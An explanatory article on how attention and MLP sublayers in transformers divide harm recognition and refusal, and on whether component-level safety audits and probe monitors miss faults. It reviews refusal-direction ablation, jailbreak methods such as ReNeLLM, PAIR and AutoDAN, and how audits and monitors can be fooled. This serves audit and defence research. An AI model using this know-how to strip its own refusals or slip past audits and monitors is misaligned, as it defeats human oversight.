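# Attention, MLPs and Safety Audits: Does Specialization Between Layer Types Hide What Auditors Look For?

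## How a transformer layer works and what a component-level audit examines

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 and used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure, often several dozen, and each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

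Developers and outside evaluators check these models for dangerous behaviour, usually by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, point out that when a model complies, this count doesn't show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but failed to refuse. In a component-level audit, evaluators try to tell these failures apart by inspecting or changing chosen components inside the model. A component here is an attention sublayer, an MLP sublayer or a piece of either.

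A component-level audit has to examine particular parts of a model. If attention and MLPs do different jobs, and safety behaviour needs both, a check on only one of them could pass a model whose fault lies in the other. Researchers disagree about how often that happens because they disagree about what each part of a layer does.

### The residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, in a table learned during training. This becomes the running vector for that token's position, and each sublayer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream computes nothing itself, and sublayers pass results to one another only through it.

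At one token position, a layer performs two additions:

x_mid = x + a

x_next = x_mid + m

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, a is the attention sublayer's update and m is the MLP's update. The MLP computes m from x_mid, so its input includes the attention update. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

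Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is a sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the sum has 65 terms: the token's original vector, 32 attention updates and 32 MLP updates. An auditor can ask how much any one term raised the score of a word such as "Sorry". The two equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each sublayer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts usually ignore this step because, for a fixed input, most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor.

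The residual stream is a running sum that doesn't record which sublayer contributed what, and it has limited space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Information stays in the stream until a later sublayer removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading information and writing its negative. An auditor who reads the stream at one depth can therefore miss information that was present a few layers earlier.

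### Attention: where a head reads and what it copies

An attention sublayer consists of heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up to a. Each head has four learned matrices. Two of them, for queries and keys, determine which positions the head reads from. At position t the head computes a query, q_t = W_Q x_t, and for every position s up to and including t it computes a key, k_s = W_K x_s. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match. A softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, then gives the attention pattern:

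A(t,s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The other two matrices determine what the head copies. The head computes a value at each position, v_s = W_V x_s, averages the values according to the pattern, and sends the result through an output matrix back into the stream:

update at t = W_O × (sum over s of A(t,s) v_s)

A small example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text is A B C A B. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query that matches this information. It copies C from that position and raises C's score as the next token. Barez and colleagues report that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model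 without MLPs. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

Where an attention head reads and what it copies are mathematically separable. The attention pattern, which is easy to draw as a heat map, shows an auditor only where the head reads. A head may put a large weight on the word "bomb" but copy nothing about danger from it, or copy a vector too small to change anything downstream. For reasons like these, researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

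### The MLP: detecting a pattern and writing a result

The MLP works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. It consists of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors: one that it compares with the stream (call it r) and one that it adds to the stream (call it w). The neuron's activation n depends on how well the stream matches r, after a nonlinear function g that in the simplest case sets negative values to zero:

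n_i = g(r_i · x_mid)

m = sum over i of n_i w_i

For example, a neuron whose r matches vectors for French cities might have a w that raises the score of "France". Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a memory in which the r vectors are keys that detect patterns and the w vectors are the stored contents. Real neurons are rarely this specific. Many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have built more readable substitutes such as transcoders, which are sparse models that imitate an MLP.

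The architecture makes attention and MLPs depend on each other. A model produces the first word of its answer from the last position of the prompt, while the dangerous word in the request may be forty tokens earlier. An MLP at the last position can respond to that word only if attention has moved information about it there. Attention in later layers, in turn, reads a residual stream that earlier MLPs have changed.

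As Barez and colleagues summarise it, attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons or layers, because single heads and neurons perform several functions and some representations seem to span several layers.

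Current models also vary this design. Many share keys and values between heads, add a gate to the MLP, or split it into "experts" of which only a few run for each token. These changes leave the two additions to the residual stream intact, but hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones and learned mixing between them. *mHC* (2025) links the training instability of the original hyper-connections to signals that grow or shrink without limit, and *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes a modified version with constraints on the mixing. Multiple streams make auditing harder because most interpretability techniques assume one stream and, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes, do not transfer directly to several.

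### Where an audit can look

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the internal objects that researchers read or modify. Six of these objects matter most to an auditor who has to choose between attention and MLPs.

| Place | What an auditor finds there | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running sum at one position and depth | Which sublayer wrote which part |
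| Attention pattern | How much each head reads from each position | What the head copies |
| Attention output | The update a, or one head's share of it | What the MLPs add |
| MLP output | The update m | How its input reached this position |
| MLP neurons | The activations n inside one MLP | Patterns spread over many neurons or layers |
| Weights | The learned matrices, identical for every prompt | What happens on a particular prompt |

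### What an auditor can do there

*Probing* means training a small classifier to read a property from internal activations. An auditor might record the attention updates at layer 10 for several hundred harmful and harmless requests, train the classifier on most of them, and test whether it can sort the rest. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful one may learn to derive the answer from stray cues. Auditors can also train a second probe on random labels as a check. If it scores nearly as well as the first, the first score is weak evidence about the model.

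*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. In one experiment that Ferrando and colleagues review, researchers found a direction in the residual stream that separated positive from negative sentiment. When they subtracted multiples of it, the model produced text of the opposite sentiment.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. An auditor could set one head's output to zero on a set of harmful requests and count how many the model no longer refuses. A component may never output zero in ordinary use, so zeroing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to what the auditor is testing. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output.

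*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". An experimenter copies a single activation from the Italy run into the France run and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The method detects only what differs between the prompts, so it would not find the components responsible for the answer being a city.

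The remaining two operations change the model's weights, whereas steering, ablation and patching change only a single run. A *weight transplant* copies chosen weights from one model into another of the same architecture. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) built one hybrid by copying only the attention weights of a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training, and another by copying only the MLP weights. *Weight editing* trains a small set of weights further and keeps the rest frozen. An auditor might change the output matrix of one MLP until the model stops giving a recipe for a toxin, and then ask for the recipe in different words.

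### Present, used, and open to change

These operations answer different questions, and much confusion about audits comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

Probing can show whether information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later component reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where a model had chosen the wrong one from about 50 candidates. This was 37 times the rate of chance.

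An auditor who relies on probe accuracy to find the layer that affects a prediction can pick the wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the positions that showed the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, patching these positions flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count.

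To learn whether the model uses information, an auditor has to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, begins with a trained probe and deletes from each activation h the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h_new = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If behaviour changes, the deleted part probably mattered, provided the deletion did not damage something else. Unchanged behaviour does not show that the part was unimportant, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route. Studying the probe more closely cannot replace the intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truthfulness probe down into finer features and found that the features best aligned with the probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

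Steering, transplants and edits address the separate question of whether changing a part would change behaviour. A successful intervention shows that the part can control the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way or that nothing else can control the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that although researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that turns refusal up or down, other structures that also cause refusal may remain unidentified. Similarly, if transplanting one set of weights restores refusal in a model that lacked it, the result shows that those weights were enough in that model, given its other components.

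Barez and colleagues accept probes for finding encoded information, giving early warning and suggesting hypotheses, but they list evaluating a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses. An audit that consists only of a probe fails this strict standard, wherever in the model the probe is placed.

### Three views of where to look

The split between attention and MLPs may hide safety-relevant computation from an audit that examines only one place. The main support for this view comes from Weng and colleagues, who find that attention updates carry the more readable signal of harm while MLP updates contribute more to refusal, so an audit of either alone would miss part of the mechanism. A rival view is that auditing the residual stream is enough, because both kinds of sublayer write to it and affect the output only through it. A third view is that safety behaviour is concentrated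 in one component type, so an audit can concentrate there too. Zong and colleagues make this case for MLP weights, which restored far more refusal than attention weights did in their transplants.

These views are less opposed than they sound, because the evidence for them comes from different operations. In the same model, a probe can detect signs of harm most clearly in attention, and transplanting MLP weights can restore refusal. They do disagree about what an auditor can safely leave out.

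An audit can miss a fault because the auditor examined the wrong component, even if nobody trained the model to conceal anything. Models trained to evade audits raise a separate problem.

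## The view that auditing one component type misses part of the safety mechanism

An audit of attention alone or MLPs alone misses part of the safety mechanism if detecting harm and refusing can occur separately and depend largely on different component types.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can represent either harm or refusal without the other. Many researchers had assumed that the direction in the residual stream that turns refusal up or down also represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's request with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few positions later, after the fixed template tokens that start the assistant's turn. In their LessWrong post on the work, they explain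 that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there in some cases.

The prompts a model gets wrong are the most informative, because its behaviour doesn't match the harmfulness of the request. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the request, harmful requests the model answered clustered with other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they clustered with harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second reflects whether the model will refuse it.

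Clusters show only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also extracted a direction from each position and used it to steer the model. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse, which did not show that the directions differed. They therefore used a task where the correct answer for a harmless request resembles a refusal. They asked the model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning that it could and "No" that it could not. They report that adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, an older Meta model, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

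A reader of the post objected that "No" is an answer here, and that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. Most measurements of refusal inside models, including those in the rest of this section, also capture a tendency to produce certain words, which may or may not amount to a decision to decline.

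Other groups have found the same separation in newer models. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, and found that the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer.

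All of these experiments measure the residual stream, where the updates from attention and MLPs are already mixed. They support the claim that harm and refusal can be separated, but they do not show which component type produces either.

### How to measure recognition and writing

Weng and colleagues addressed that gap by measuring each update separately. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched sentence structure. In models trained as assistants, they measured at the position where the model produces the first word of its answer.

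For *harmfulness recognition*, they trained one linear probe on each layer's attention updates and another on its MLP updates. They used 70 pairs for training and 30 for testing. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An update can have a high AUC and still only repeat what the residual stream already holds. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the stream before and after each update. In the notation of the previous section, where x enters the layer, x_mid follows attention and x_next follows the MLP, the *separability gains* are:

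attention gain = AUC[x_mid] − AUC[x]

MLP gain = AUC[x_next] − AUC[x_mid]

For refusal they chose eight refusal words, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and eight compliance words, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". They took a residual state h from some depth and applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to it, as if the model ended there. This gives a score z, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The *Refusal Evidence Score* is:

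RES(h) = log(sum of exp(z) over refusal words) − log(sum of exp(z) over compliance words)

The softmax divides both sums by the same number, so RES is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities. A score of 2.3 means the refusal words together are about ten times as likely as the compliance words.

The *Refusal Writing Score* of an update is the change in RES when the model adds that update to the stream:

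RWS of attention = RES(x_mid) − RES(x)

RWS of the MLP = RES(x_next) − RES(x_mid)

An MLP that made "Sorry" more likely on every prompt would get a high writing score without responding to harm. The last step therefore subtracts the MLP's average writing score on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. If an MLP raises RES by 2.0 on average on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective gap is 1.5.

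Each score is the difference between two successive states, so a model's scores add up to the total change in RES from the first layer to the last. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with reasoning mode off, the gaps in these scores between harmful and harmless prompts sum to 16.73 for the MLPs and −1.94 for attention. By this accounting, the MLPs produce more than the whole difference in refusal evidence, and attention slightly reduces it.

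### Results from 18 pairs of models

Weng and colleagues applied these measures to 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, trained to predict text, and an instruct model, which the developer trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training).

Averaged over layers, attention updates separated harmful from harmless prompts with a higher AUC than MLP updates in all 36 models. The difference was largest in early layers and narrowed with depth. Early attention also produced positive separability gains, whereas the gains from MLPs were close to zero or slightly negative. MLP updates still did better than chance, so a probe on MLPs can detect harmful prompts, but less clearly.

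Part of this result follows from the architecture. The token at the end of the template is the same for every prompt, so the vector entering the first layer there is identical for harmful and harmless requests. Any information that later distinguishes them at that position must arrive through attention, and an MLP there can only make that information easier for a linear probe to read. MLPs at the positions of the request's words may have done much of the computation that recognises harm before attention copied the result forward. Measurements at one position can't show whether a component recognised the harm or only passed on the result.

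Post-training did not systematically raise the AUC of either component type. Harm was already readable in the base models, a finding that fits the idea that models learn what harmful content looks like from ordinary text. Refusal writing changed much more:

| Measure | MLPs | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which net refusal writing rose after post-training | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Ratio of negative to positive writing, base → instruct | 0.78 → 0.32 | 1.66 → 1.20 |
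| Writing towards refusal words relative to control words, base → instruct | 1.10 → 4.20 | 0.77 → 1.63 |

A ratio above 1 in the second row means the combined attention updates still moved the stream away from refusal more than towards it. The third row compares each component type's positive writing with the same measure for 16 control vocabularies of the same size. A value near 1 would mean the MLPs were just writing strongly in every direction.

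MLP refusal writing also moved towards the end of the network. The median share of positive MLP writing from the final quarter of the layers rose from 23.01% in base models to 63.86% in instruct models. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise in writing itself, because the researchers measured the instruct models at the end of a chat template but the base models at the last token of plain input. When they repeated the comparison on six pairs with identical text and positions, net MLP writing rose in all six, but the late share rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the late share fell slightly, from 25.41% to 22.60%. Much of the late concentration may therefore depend on the chat format.

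### Do late MLPs write the refusal?

A score that projects the residual stream onto the output vocabulary may favour late layers. The unembedding matrix is trained to decode the final state, and earlier layers may represent a tendency to refuse in a form that this matrix cannot decode. The score would then attribute the tendency to a late MLP that only converted it into a decodable form.

Weng and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the words they chose. They built three alternative vocabularies for each of three models, one from earlier research and two from the words that best separated the model's own refusals from its compliant answers. MLP writing exceeded attention writing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and vocabulary. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longest data-driven list, where attention scored 7.73 and MLPs 7.16. These checks make it unlikely that the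 result depends on a few hand-picked words. They don't resolve the concern about depth, because every version uses the same matrix to read intermediate states.

Kompella and Mahajan provide better evidence on that point with a gradient-based method. They estimated how much the final score of a refusal word depends on each block's output, including its effects through later layers. An early component can score highly on this measure even if applying the vocabulary matrix directly to its output wouldn't reveal its effect. They found that in the last layer of Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses groups of small MLPs in place of single ones, the experts contributed +9.5 to refusal and attention contributed −8.9. All other layers contributed close to zero.

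This is evidence that late MLPs write refusal, but also that late attention strongly opposes it. When the researchers halved the output of that last attention sublayer, the model refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 9%. In a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, projecting attention's output directly onto the vocabulary put its contribution to refusal near zero, but the gradient method found that attention opposed refusal as strongly as an MLP block supported it. An auditor who looked only for MLPs that write refusal would overlook attention's role in suppressing it.

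*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) finds a smaller role for MLPs in writing the refusal signal. The study uses pairs of sensitive and control prompts, and covers Chinese political censorship as well as harmful requests. It measures how much each component directly contributes to favoring a refusal word over the word that would begin a normal answer. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs supplied about 23% of this effect, while Weng and colleagues attribute the whole net effect in the same model to MLPs. The two studies use different prompts and scores, so their figures don't directly contradict each other, but the share an auditor assigns to MLPs depends on how the auditor measures it.

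Frank's main finding concerns a single attention head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. The head contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the output, yet disabling it lowered the refusal contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Swapping its activation for one from a control prompt closed only about 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and control prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found attention heads that write along a refusal direction. In three models, removing the top five such heads reduced the residual stream's alignment with that direction more than removing random heads did. Together, these results show that Weng and colleagues' title, "Attention Sees, MLP Refuses", oversimplifies the division between layer types. Attention also helps to start, strengthen and oppose refusal, which is another reason not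 to audit MLPs alone.

### When refusal appears in models that reason

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Weng and colleagues studied six such models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Probes detected harmfulness above chance at every sampled position, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning than at its boundaries. MLP refusal writing stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position just before the visible answer. With reasoning switched off, the medians at that position were 13.94 for MLPs and −1.47 for attention.

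An auditor who measured refusal writing only during the reasoning would therefore find almost none, even in a model that goes on to refuse. The reasoning may still affect refusal despite the low score. RES measures the pull towards particular next words, and during a chain of thought the next word is rarely "Sorry" or "Sure", whatever the model does later. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that when reasoning begins, the deep layers push words such as "Okay" and "Alright" towards the top of the ranking, whether or not the eventual response is harmful.

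Steering experiments suggest that refusal builds up during generation. Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B in a single pass. This made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the last layer. When they added the direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. The text a model has already written becomes input for its later tokens, and a score that covers one position at a time doesn't capture this route to refusal.

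Attention may also undo refusal shortly before the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a sudden drop in the refusal signal at the end of the reasoning, on harmful prompts but not on benign ones, and traces it to attention heads that reduce refusal. An auditor of a reasoning model therefore has to choose carefully which token positions to examine, as well as which components.

### Patching attention and restoring MLPs

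Weng and colleagues tested whether attention's information about harm leads to the refusal that MLPs write. They changed the attention updates and then blocked the effect at later MLPs.

In one version of the experiment, they started with a harmless prompt and its matched harmful partner. They selected a few attention layers where harm was most readable, and a few MLP layers where refusal writing first became sustained. In Qwen3-8B these were attention layers 18 to 21 and MLP layers 21 to 23, out of 36. They then ran the harmless prompt in three ways:

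1. In the clean run they changed nothing. The model refused 11 of 100 harmless prompts.
2. In the patched run they replaced the selected attention updates with those from the harmful partner. Refusals rose to 39.
3. In the restored run they kept the patch but set the selected MLP updates back to their values from the clean run. Refusals fell to 14.

If S is the final refusal score in each run, the total effect of the patch splits exactly into a part that the restoration blocks and a part that remains:

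T = S_patched − S_clean

B = S_patched − S_restored

R = S_restored − S_clean

T = B + R

The patch added 28 refusals, and restoring three MLP updates removed 25 of them. The restoration also blocked 65% of the patch's effect on the underlying refusal score. In the reverse patch, which put attention updates from harmless prompts into harmful ones, it blocked 69%.

Results varied widely between models with reasoning off:

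| Model | Harmless prompts refused, of 100: clean, patched, restored | Effect on the score blocked by restoring MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11, 24, 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11, 39, 14 | 65% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14, 58, 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29, 29, 31 | 19% |

The evidence from Qwen3.5-9B is weak. Restoration blocked 19% of the effect in this direction and 11% in the other, and the attention patch alone had not changed the number of refusals. This may be partly because the model mixes ordinary attention with another kind of layer. The three models also tested with reasoning on provide little behavioural support either. In Qwen3-8B, for example, refusals went from 7 to 9 and back to 7. The patch came after the model had written its reasoning and left that text unchanged.

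Restoring any part of a clean run might undo some of the patch, so as a control, Weng and colleagues restored either MLP updates or attention updates at the same later layers, on 50 pairs that they had not used to choose the layers. Restoring MLP updates removed 26.5% of the patch's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma-4-12B. Restoring attention updates removed 19.2% of the effect in Gemma, but increased it by 15.4% in Llama and 34.6% in Qwen, so the later attention updates had been reducing the effect in those two models. This fits the opposing role of late attention that Kompella and Mahajan found in other models.

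The comparison somewhat favours MLPs, because the researchers chose the layers based on their MLP writing. Attention might have done better at layers chosen for attention. Still, the gap is large in all three models and supports the claim that much of attention's influence on refusal passes through later MLPs.

The choice of MLP layers mattered less than it would if a precise circuit carried the effect. For each of the three models, the researchers also tried restoring a random set of later MLP layers, equal in number to the selected set. In Gemma-4-12B, the random set blocked 73.5% of the effect in one direction and 84.4% in the other, compared with 82.3% and 86.6% for the selected set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random set blocked 49.3%, compared with 64.4% for the selected set, although the two sets shared three of their five layers. Many MLPs seem to carry the effect, so an auditor who checks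 only a handful may miss others that also carry it.

Qwen3-8B showed the clearest difference between the selected and random layers. Its random layers were 32, 33 and 35, all close to the output, where the vocabulary score tends to be highest. Intervening on them blocked only about 30% of the effect, less than half as much as intervening on the selected layers, 21 to 23. Interventions are therefore not necessarily most effective in the layers with the highest scores, and an auditor who used the score to choose which layers to edit could choose poorly.

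### What an audit of one type would miss

An auditor might pass a model because a probe trained on its attention updates separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. If refusal writing has failed, the model will answer the harmful requests anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce models in this state. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data such as general instructions, code and maths problems. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

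Cao and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe on the residual stream worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the same kind of probe lost much of its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests in the models that refused less.

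The researchers also placed probes on attention and MLP updates in 46 of the models. The table gives the median separation between harmful and harmless requests as a fraction of its value in the original model:

| Where the probe reads | End of request, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
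| Attention updates | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| MLP updates | 1.02 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Attention and MLP probes at the end of the request would both pass these models. At the end of the template, the loss is largest in the MLP updates, as Weng and colleagues' account would predict, but an attention probe also detects most of it. In this experiment, an auditor's choice of token position mattered more than the choice between attention and MLPs.

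The result also depends on how the auditor scores the probe. At the end of the template, the probe on the residual stream still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.981. An auditor who looked only at AUC, the measure Weng and colleagues use for recognition, would see little wrong. But with the original model's threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there in the models with weakened refusal.

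An inspection of weights can fail in a different way, because the component where a fault shows most clearly may not be the one that was changed. In 120 of the 138 models, Cao and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention matrices and left the MLP weights as they were. Refusal weakened in 66 of those 120. An auditor who compared MLP weights before and after fine-tuning would have found no difference, although the loss was greatest in the MLP outputs.

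Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning by a different method. They measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in each weight matrix. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. The earlier layers retained information relevant to refusal, and a few safety examples could restore the behaviour. Their causal test replaced the whole residual stream at a given layer, so it supports a failure in the late layers but does not show whether the MLPs or attention there are responsible.

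A harmfulness probe that survives fine-tuning could still serve as a monitor that blocks requests the model no longer refuses. In the Qwen2 model, Zhao and colleagues' monitor, Latent Guard, detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, across 15 models, such monitors did no better than using the model's own refusals as the detector at the same false alarm rate. A probe adds most where refusal has weakened but the signal of harm has not, as in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

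The opposite error is to check the MLPs and miss a failure of recognition. Weng and colleagues compared several kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a harmful request as an innocent-looking task such as completing code, succeeded most often. It produced the weakest signs of harm in attention and fairly weak refusal writing. The PAIR and AutoDAN methods left more of the harm signal in place, but refusal writing was still weak. An auditor who tested MLP writing only on plainly worded harmful requests would find it strong and could pass a model that fails to recognise the same requests in disguise.

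Running the MLP check on the disguised requests does reveal the failure, because MLPs that receive little information about harm write little refusal. A low MLP score can therefore reveal a fault in either step, while a good attention probe result doesn't show whether refusal follows. But the MLP score alone can't distinguish a model that failed to detect the harm from one that detected it and answered anyway, and reading the model's answer would reveal the failure just as well. To find the cause, an auditor needs both measurements on the same prompts. Weng and colleagues used both to choose which reminder to add to a request, and made fewer errors than with either measurement alone.

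## The view that the residual stream is enough

An auditor can obtain Weng and colleagues' attention and MLP measurements from the residual stream alone, because subtracting successive states gives the two updates:

a = x_mid − x

m = x_next − x_mid

On this view, an audit of the residual stream already covers both component types, and auditors have no need to examine them separately.

### What the stream determines

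Anyone who has the stream and the weights can also compute the attention patterns, by recomputing each head's queries and keys. They can compute the activations of MLP neurons too, whose only input is x_mid. An auditor who records the stream at every layer, half-step and position can therefore use the weights to compute every update, attention pattern and neuron activation.

The stream is also the only route to the output. Layer 11's only input is the stream that leaves layer 10, so the vectors leaving layer 10 at all positions determine the probabilities of the next token. A signal of harm that still affects the next token must be somewhere in those vectors, whichever sublayer wrote it.

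In principle, even a probe on a single update has no advantage. A linear probe on an MLP's update computes w · m, which equals

w · x_next − w · x_mid

A linear probe on an update, with weights w, is equivalent to a linear probe on the stream after and before that update, with weights w and −w. Given both states and enough training examples, a stream probe can therefore do at least as well as a probe on the update.

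*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) takes the argument further by showing that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions for this proof hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so its final-layer states correspond to exactly one input text. An auditor could in theory recover the text from those states, run the model again and observe everything inside it, but doing this efficiently is hard.

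This version of the argument is too broad, because it also applies to the prompt and the weights. Together they determine every activation, but reading the prompt is not an audit of the model. The residual stream is useful to an auditor only if simple tools can extract what matters from it. They often can, which is the best support for the view.

### The single refusal direction

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. When they deleted the part of the stream along this direction at every layer, half-step and position, as in amnesic probing,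 the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless ones. The researchers didn't need to know which component had written the direction, because they removed it after every update.

Later work complicates the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested.

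In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The categories included harmful requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. But steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

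Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. An auditor who tracked only the safety direction would miss the mechanisms behind those refusals. But all 11 directions came from the residual stream, so this evidence against relying on one direction doesn't show that auditors need to look outside the stream.

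### A misuse monitor for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used residual-stream probes on a commercial model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the hidden state of every token at one layer near the middle of the model. The simplest design scores each token and takes the average:

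score = (1/n) × sum over tokens j of w · x_j

Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt works poorly on long inputs. Suppose 20 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt describe an attack and score +5 each, while the rest score −0.1 each. The average is about −0.09, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window of tokens instead.

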